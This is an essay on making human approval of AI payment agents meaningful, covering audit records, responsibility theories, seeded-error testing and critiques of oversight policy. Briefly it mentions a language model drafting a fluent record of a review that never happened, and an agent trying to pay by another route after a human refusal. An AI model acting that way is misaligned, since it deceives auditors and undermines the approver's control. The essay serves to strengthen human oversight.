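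A record also helps only if it contains something that a careless reviewer could not have written. "Relevant data considered, approved, 14:32" takes two seconds and could appear automatically. A better record for the invoice might be:

> The new account ends in 7731, but the last confirmed payment went to one ending in 2046. I phoned the supplier on the number that was on file before the change. The supplier's bookkeeper read out 2046 and knew nothing about a new account, so I refused the payment.

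An auditor can check this against the payment history and the phone log. The approver could have made up the call, but lying about a specific event is much riskier than ticking a box. The agent shouldn't draft the record for her, because a language model can easily write a fluent account of a review that never happened.

If each detailed record took two minutes to write, the 500 invoices that Microsoft's agent can process in a day would require almost 17 hours of writing. A company could hire more approvers, or it could let software release routine payments and log them as automatic. Logging them as automatic is more honest than recording a manager's approval for payments she didn't have time to read. Data protection law similarly lets organisations automate many decisions about people, provided they accept the required safeguards.

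Records can also be informative in bulk, once some errors have come to light. Suppose an official upheld all 1,000 of the software's benefit refusals last year, and claimants later overturned 20 of them using evidence that was already in their files. If she had had even a 20% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of her missing all 20 would be:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

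Her authority to change the decisions would then be a weak defence, because she almost certainly did not read the files carefully. Payments produce fewer such appeals, because a thief won't contest a transfer to his own account and a supplier overpaid by €200 may not report it.

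## Criteria for a substantive approval and how to test them

The official who upheld 1,000 refusals had the authority to change every one of them, so authority alone doesn't make a review substantive. Two philosophical accounts describe what else is needed. One concerns whether the outcome would have changed had the facts been different, and the other concerns what the reviewer needs in order to do her job.

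### Whether the payment would have stopped if the facts were different

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) in response to weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, because someone in the loop might just press a button when a light comes on. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process behind it is her own and would respond to strong reasons against the action. Someone with agoraphobia may know that she ought to go outside to help an injured neighbour and still be unable to leave the house, so her decision doesn't respond to a reason she recognises.

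Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems made up of people, software and rules. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. They take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and so would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

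The company wants to pay €48,200 because it owes its supplier that sum. An approver who reads "matches purchase order, approved supplier" and clicks will release the money whoever owns the account. If the supplier really has changed banks, the payment is correct only by luck. An approver who phones the supplier would have stopped the payment if the account had belonged to a thief, so her decision depends on who owns the account.

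The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both parts of this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

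The €48,200 payment could easily have the same gap. The clerk knows the new account number came from an email but assumes the approver checks every payment. The approver accepts responsibility for the payment but assumes "approved supplier" means the bank account has been approved too. Both are acting honestly, but nobody who understands the risk feels responsible for it.

Someone can also be responsible for getting into a position where she can't do her job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should find out before a flight whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for what follows. But he relies on engineers and inspectors for much of this, and if they failed, responsibility may trace back to them. By the same reasoning, an approver should ask where the agent gets its account numbers before she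 agrees to approve its payments, and the agent's supplier should make it easy for her to find out.

### What the approver needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who supervises a system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that she can do this only if she meets four conditions:

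- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what she can do about it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders can deprive her of this.
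- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

The approver who clicked had causal power because her "decline" button worked. She lacked epistemic access because the screen didn't show that the account had changed and she had no particular reason to look. If this was her three-hundredth request of the day, approval fatigue may have reduced her self-control. If her manager judges her by how fast she clears the queue, her intentions may not fit the role well.

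According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. The approver isn't morally responsible for the loss if she couldn't reasonably have known about the account, even though her name is in the log.

The two accounts disagree about an approver who knowingly sends the money to herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends, and give the example of a commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. Sterz and colleagues would consider the approver's oversight ineffective because she lacks fitting intentions.

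Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow the relevant reasons to belong to someone other than the operator. Software that pays a fixed monthly fee to a confirmed account could therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves each payment.

### A working list for payments

Neither account is specific enough for a finance department to know what to check. The seven criteria below combine both accounts with the regulators' criteria and lessons from the payment cases.

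| Criterion | Sign that it is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop or change the payment | Money leaves before she answers, or after she has refused | Causal power in Sterz and colleagues; the ICO's draft guidance |
| Independent evidence | Everything she sees comes from the agent or from records it relied on | Synthesis, from Citibank's transfer, supplier fraud and hospital double checks |
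| Competence | She can't say what "approved supplier" covers | The ICO's draft guidance and the AI Act |
| Enough time | She spends no longer on €48,200 to a new account than on €200 to an old one | Sterz and colleagues; Mitchell and colleagues |
| No penalty for refusing | Refusing requires a report, while approving takes one click | Sterz and colleagues; EDPS |
| A decision that depends on the evidence | She gives the same answer when the decisive fact changes | Tracking in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
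| The approved payment is the one sent | The bank's record shows another payee, account or amount | Synthesis, from dynamic linking, signed mandates and Citibank's transfer |

The independent evidence criterion goes further than epistemic access, which requires the approver to know enough but doesn't specify where that knowledge comes from. The source matters for payments because a clear, detailed summary can still be based on a forged email.

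Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their conditions, arguing that it only makes a person more likely to have the knowledge and self-control she needs. Competence is a separate criterion here because a company can test it in advance by asking approvers a few questions and can fix gaps with training, whereas training wouldn't give approvers evidence that the screen doesn't show.

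Penalties for refusing can be subtle. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could officially overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more notices.

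Accountability can also discourage refusals. Sterz and colleagues expect people to take more care if they have to justify their decisions. But if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, some will let a doubtful result through to avoid writing one. A company could ask for the same one-line reason whether the approver accepts or refuses a payment to a new account.

The list leaves out fitting intentions because a company can't observe them directly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions from supervising badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. For payments, an older remedy is to require a second approver, which makes theft harder whatever the first approver intends.

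The last criterion is that the bank sends the payment the reviewer approved. Citibank's reviewers approved one payment and the bank sent another. Even an approver who perfectly assesses the payment on her screen has no control over what leaves the bank if the bank sends a different one.

A company should treat the sixth criterion as the main test. If an approver fails it, the first five help explain why. These mostly describe what she needs for her decision to depend on the evidence.

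### Why the rejection rate says little

How often approvers say no is the easiest measure to collect. According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), some European guidance treats a reviewer who agrees with the software too often as a sign that the decisions are really automated. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, a figure as ambiguous as the acceptance rates for payment agents.

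Suppose that 10,000 payments include 50 faulty ones, and that an approver rejects 50 payments at random. On average she will stop:

50 × (50 ÷ 10,000) = 0.25 faulty payments

A reviewer's rejection rate can match the share of payments that are faulty even if she catches almost none of the faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 payments are faulty and she rejects 50 at random, so that both rates are 0.5%. She has about a 78% chance of stopping no faulty payments, and on average she catches 0.5% of them. A colleague who also rejects 50 payments, but after checking for changed accounts, might stop 40 of the faulty ones, a catch rate of 80%.

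In the real queue, though, the company learns about many faulty payments late, or never, so it can't calculate anyone's catch rate reliably.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that the company places in the approval queue and blocks from execution. For example, somebody copies a genuine payment request and changes the last four digits of the account number. The approver sees the altered request among her ordinary payments. If she approves it, the software records a miss and does not send the payment.

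Suppose she catches all 60 seeded errors. Her true miss rate is probably not zero, because she may have been lucky. If she really missed 5% of such errors, the chance of her catching all 60 would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

A miss rate much above 5% would therefore make her perfect score very surprising. Statisticians call the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result the 95% upper bound. When there are no misses, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded errors:

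| Seeded errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If she missed one of the 60, the bound would rise to about 8%. The calculation also assumes that all 60 errors are about equally hard to catch. If they were 15 changed accounts, 15 duplicate invoices, 15 inflated prices and 15 invented suppliers, the bound for each type would be about 18%, even if she caught them all.

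If the company keeps seeded errors rare, at one in every 100 payments, collecting 60 results takes 6,000 payments, or 75 working days for an approver who reviews 80 a day. Even that rate would triple the number of faults she sees if 0.5% of ordinary payments are faulty. This could make her more alert, which is good for the company, but her catch rate might fall if the seeding stopped.

Airports already use seeded errors. A technique called Threat Image Projection shows baggage screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals during X-ray screening, then immediately tells them whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends it as a model for other kinds of oversight, because people become less vigilant when faults are rare. The EDPS doesn't cite any catch rates, so its account is weak evidence of how well the method works.

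Anthropic used essentially the same method in its experiment with confirmation prompts and found a weakness that the high approval rate in ordinary use could not have revealed.

A baggage screener can usually find the evidence she needs in the image, whereas an approver may have to phone the supplier. If the approver calls about a seeded error, she wastes the supplier's time and may convince its bookkeeper that somebody has hacked the company. To avoid this, the software could reveal the test as soon as she puts the payment on hold. The test would then measure whether she notices the changed account, but not whether she would handle the call well.

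The company also has to think of the right errors to seed. Citibank's team would not have seeded a payment with the FRONT and FUND boxes left empty, because all three reviewers thought such a payment was correct. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors, using the software manual and past frauds.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure (Goodhart's law). If approvers' bonuses depended on catching planted errors, they might learn to recognise the company's fake invoices without getting better at detecting real fraud.

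### Time, refusals and the bank's record

Some criteria don't require an experiment. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, an approver can complete 80 in two hours:

7,200 seconds ÷ 90 seconds = 80

If a full check takes 90 seconds, a reviewer can complete at most 80 in two hours. If the log shows that she approved 400 payments in that time, at least 320 of them did not get a full check. A longer review time doesn't prove that a payment was checked, because one that stayed open on her screen for 90 seconds may have waited while she answered an email.

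Mitchell and colleagues also suggest looking for changes over time. Reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same are a warning sign, as are reviewers who spend no more time on complex work than on simple work. Shorter reviews could also mean that an approver has become better at her job, so a company should compare her review times with her catch rate before drawing conclusions.

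The company can test the approver's power by having someone refuse a harmless test payment, then checking whether it stays refused and whether the agent tries to pay by another route. It can test whether it sends what she approved by changing the account number in a draft after her approval, which should make the software ask for a new one. The company should also compare its approval records with the bank's list of completed payments every day, because the bank's list shows what left the account.

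### Changing the evidence and the recommendation separately

An approver may catch many faulty payments only because the agent warned her about them. To find out whether she relies on the evidence or on the recommendation, the company has to vary them separately. In one test, the agent always recommends "approve", but some payments go to the supplier's confirmed account and others to an unknown one. In another, the evidence stays the same and the recommendation changes from "approve" to "hold".

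The following invented results show how many payments two approvers released out of 20 in each situation:

| Account | Agent's recommendation | Released by Anna | Released by Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Approve | 20 | 20 |
| Unknown | Approve | 18 | 2 |
| Confirmed | Hold | 7 | 17 |
| Unknown | Hold | 4 | 0 |

Changing the account hardly affects Anna's decisions, but changing the recommendation reverses most of them. Beth does almost the opposite. An agent in ordinary use recommends approving most payments, including the ones where it has been deceived. When the agent recommends approval, Anna stops only 2 of 20 payments to an unknown account. Her manager might well still think of her as a critical reviewer, because she refused 31 of the 80 payments overall.

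The recommendation has some effect on Beth, as it should. A warning from a good agent is evidence, and holding three sound payments to investigate may be sensible. The worrying result is approving a payment because the agent recommends it when the other evidence is clearly against it.

The payments to confirmed accounts matter as much as the others. An approver who refused everything would stop every thief, but her decisions wouldn't depend on the evidence either. Nozick's theory has two conditions for the same reason.

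The test payments should also differ in only one respect. If the invoices with unknown accounts also contain spelling mistakes, the approver may be reacting to the spelling, as the software did to the snow. She shouldn't see the same invoice twice, so the company needs sets of similar invoices and should assign them to the four situations at random. With only 20 payments in each situation, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 16 could not.

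### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Green thinks policies on human oversight often do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues the policies share two flaws.

Most research suggests that people can't reliably supervise automated systems in the way that policies expect. They follow bad advice and often overrule good advice. For example, American judges who depart from risk scores tend to detain people whose scores favoured release. Green adds that people have to supervise systems that organisations adopted because the systems outperform people, and that judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

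The second flaw follows from the first. If a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe, an agency can adopt it without fixing it and blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green doesn't deny that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

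Something similar could happen with the €48,200 payment. The vendor can advertise its agent's accuracy and also reassure customers that a person approves every payment. If the money goes to a thief, the log will contain the approver's name, but not the names of the manager who let a clerk change bank details based on an email or the manager who gave the approver 400 payments to review in two hours.

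Green proposes replacing this reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. If the plan depends on human reviewers, the agency would also have to use experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use the system, to show that reviewers can do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the reviewers after the system is in use.

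Green would give algorithms the largest role where they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Paying a monthly fee to a confirmed account is one example, and he warns that too much human involvement in such decisions can make them worse. Judging whether an unusual consulting bill is reasonable needs more discretion, so a person should normally decide, with the agent assisting only if tests show that it helps.

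Sterz and colleagues reply that we shouldn't dismiss human oversight before we are clear about what makes it effective. They point to cases in which people caught a machine's errors. In one, which Green also cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. Failures by reviewers who lacked time, information or real authority don't show that reviewers who have them would also fail. But Green's evidence of failure includes judges with plenty of authority, so authority alone is not enough.

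The first flaw he describes may be less serious for some payments than for the decisions he studied. An approver can ask the supplier whether an account is its own, but a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can look up. Approving the consulting bill is closer to the judge's task.

The second flaw is harder to answer because, as Green points out, it would remain even if reviewers were good at their job. An excellent approver could make it easier for a company to keep a careless procedure for changing bank details. The EDPS agrees that reviewers should not become scapegoats, and wants each failure to lead to an investigation of the whole system. It also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be wrong or biased. He would have organisations rotate reviewers, involve several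 people in decisions and publish the results of tests of their oversight. Much of this is close to what Green wants.

The two philosophical accounts also offer the approver some protection, though employers and courts don't have to accept either. Sterz and colleagues hold her responsible only if she had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the loss, and the test results would be good evidence of whether she did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would trace responsibility back to whoever put her in a position where she could not do her job.

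People may also feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had a choice. How they felt doesn't settle who was to blame, but a company that gives its approvers no real choice shouldn't expect them to feel responsible for what they approve.

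Green's proposal is for governments, and a finance department has no public to consult. The closest equivalent might be for the company's audit committee to see the test results before the agent starts drafting payments, and regularly afterwards. If the results showed that Anna had released 18 of 20 payments to unknown accounts, replacing her might not help, because her successor would use the same screen. The committee could instead have the payment history put at the top of the screen, stop the agent from drafting payments to changed accounts until somebody has phoned the supplier, and have the test repeated.
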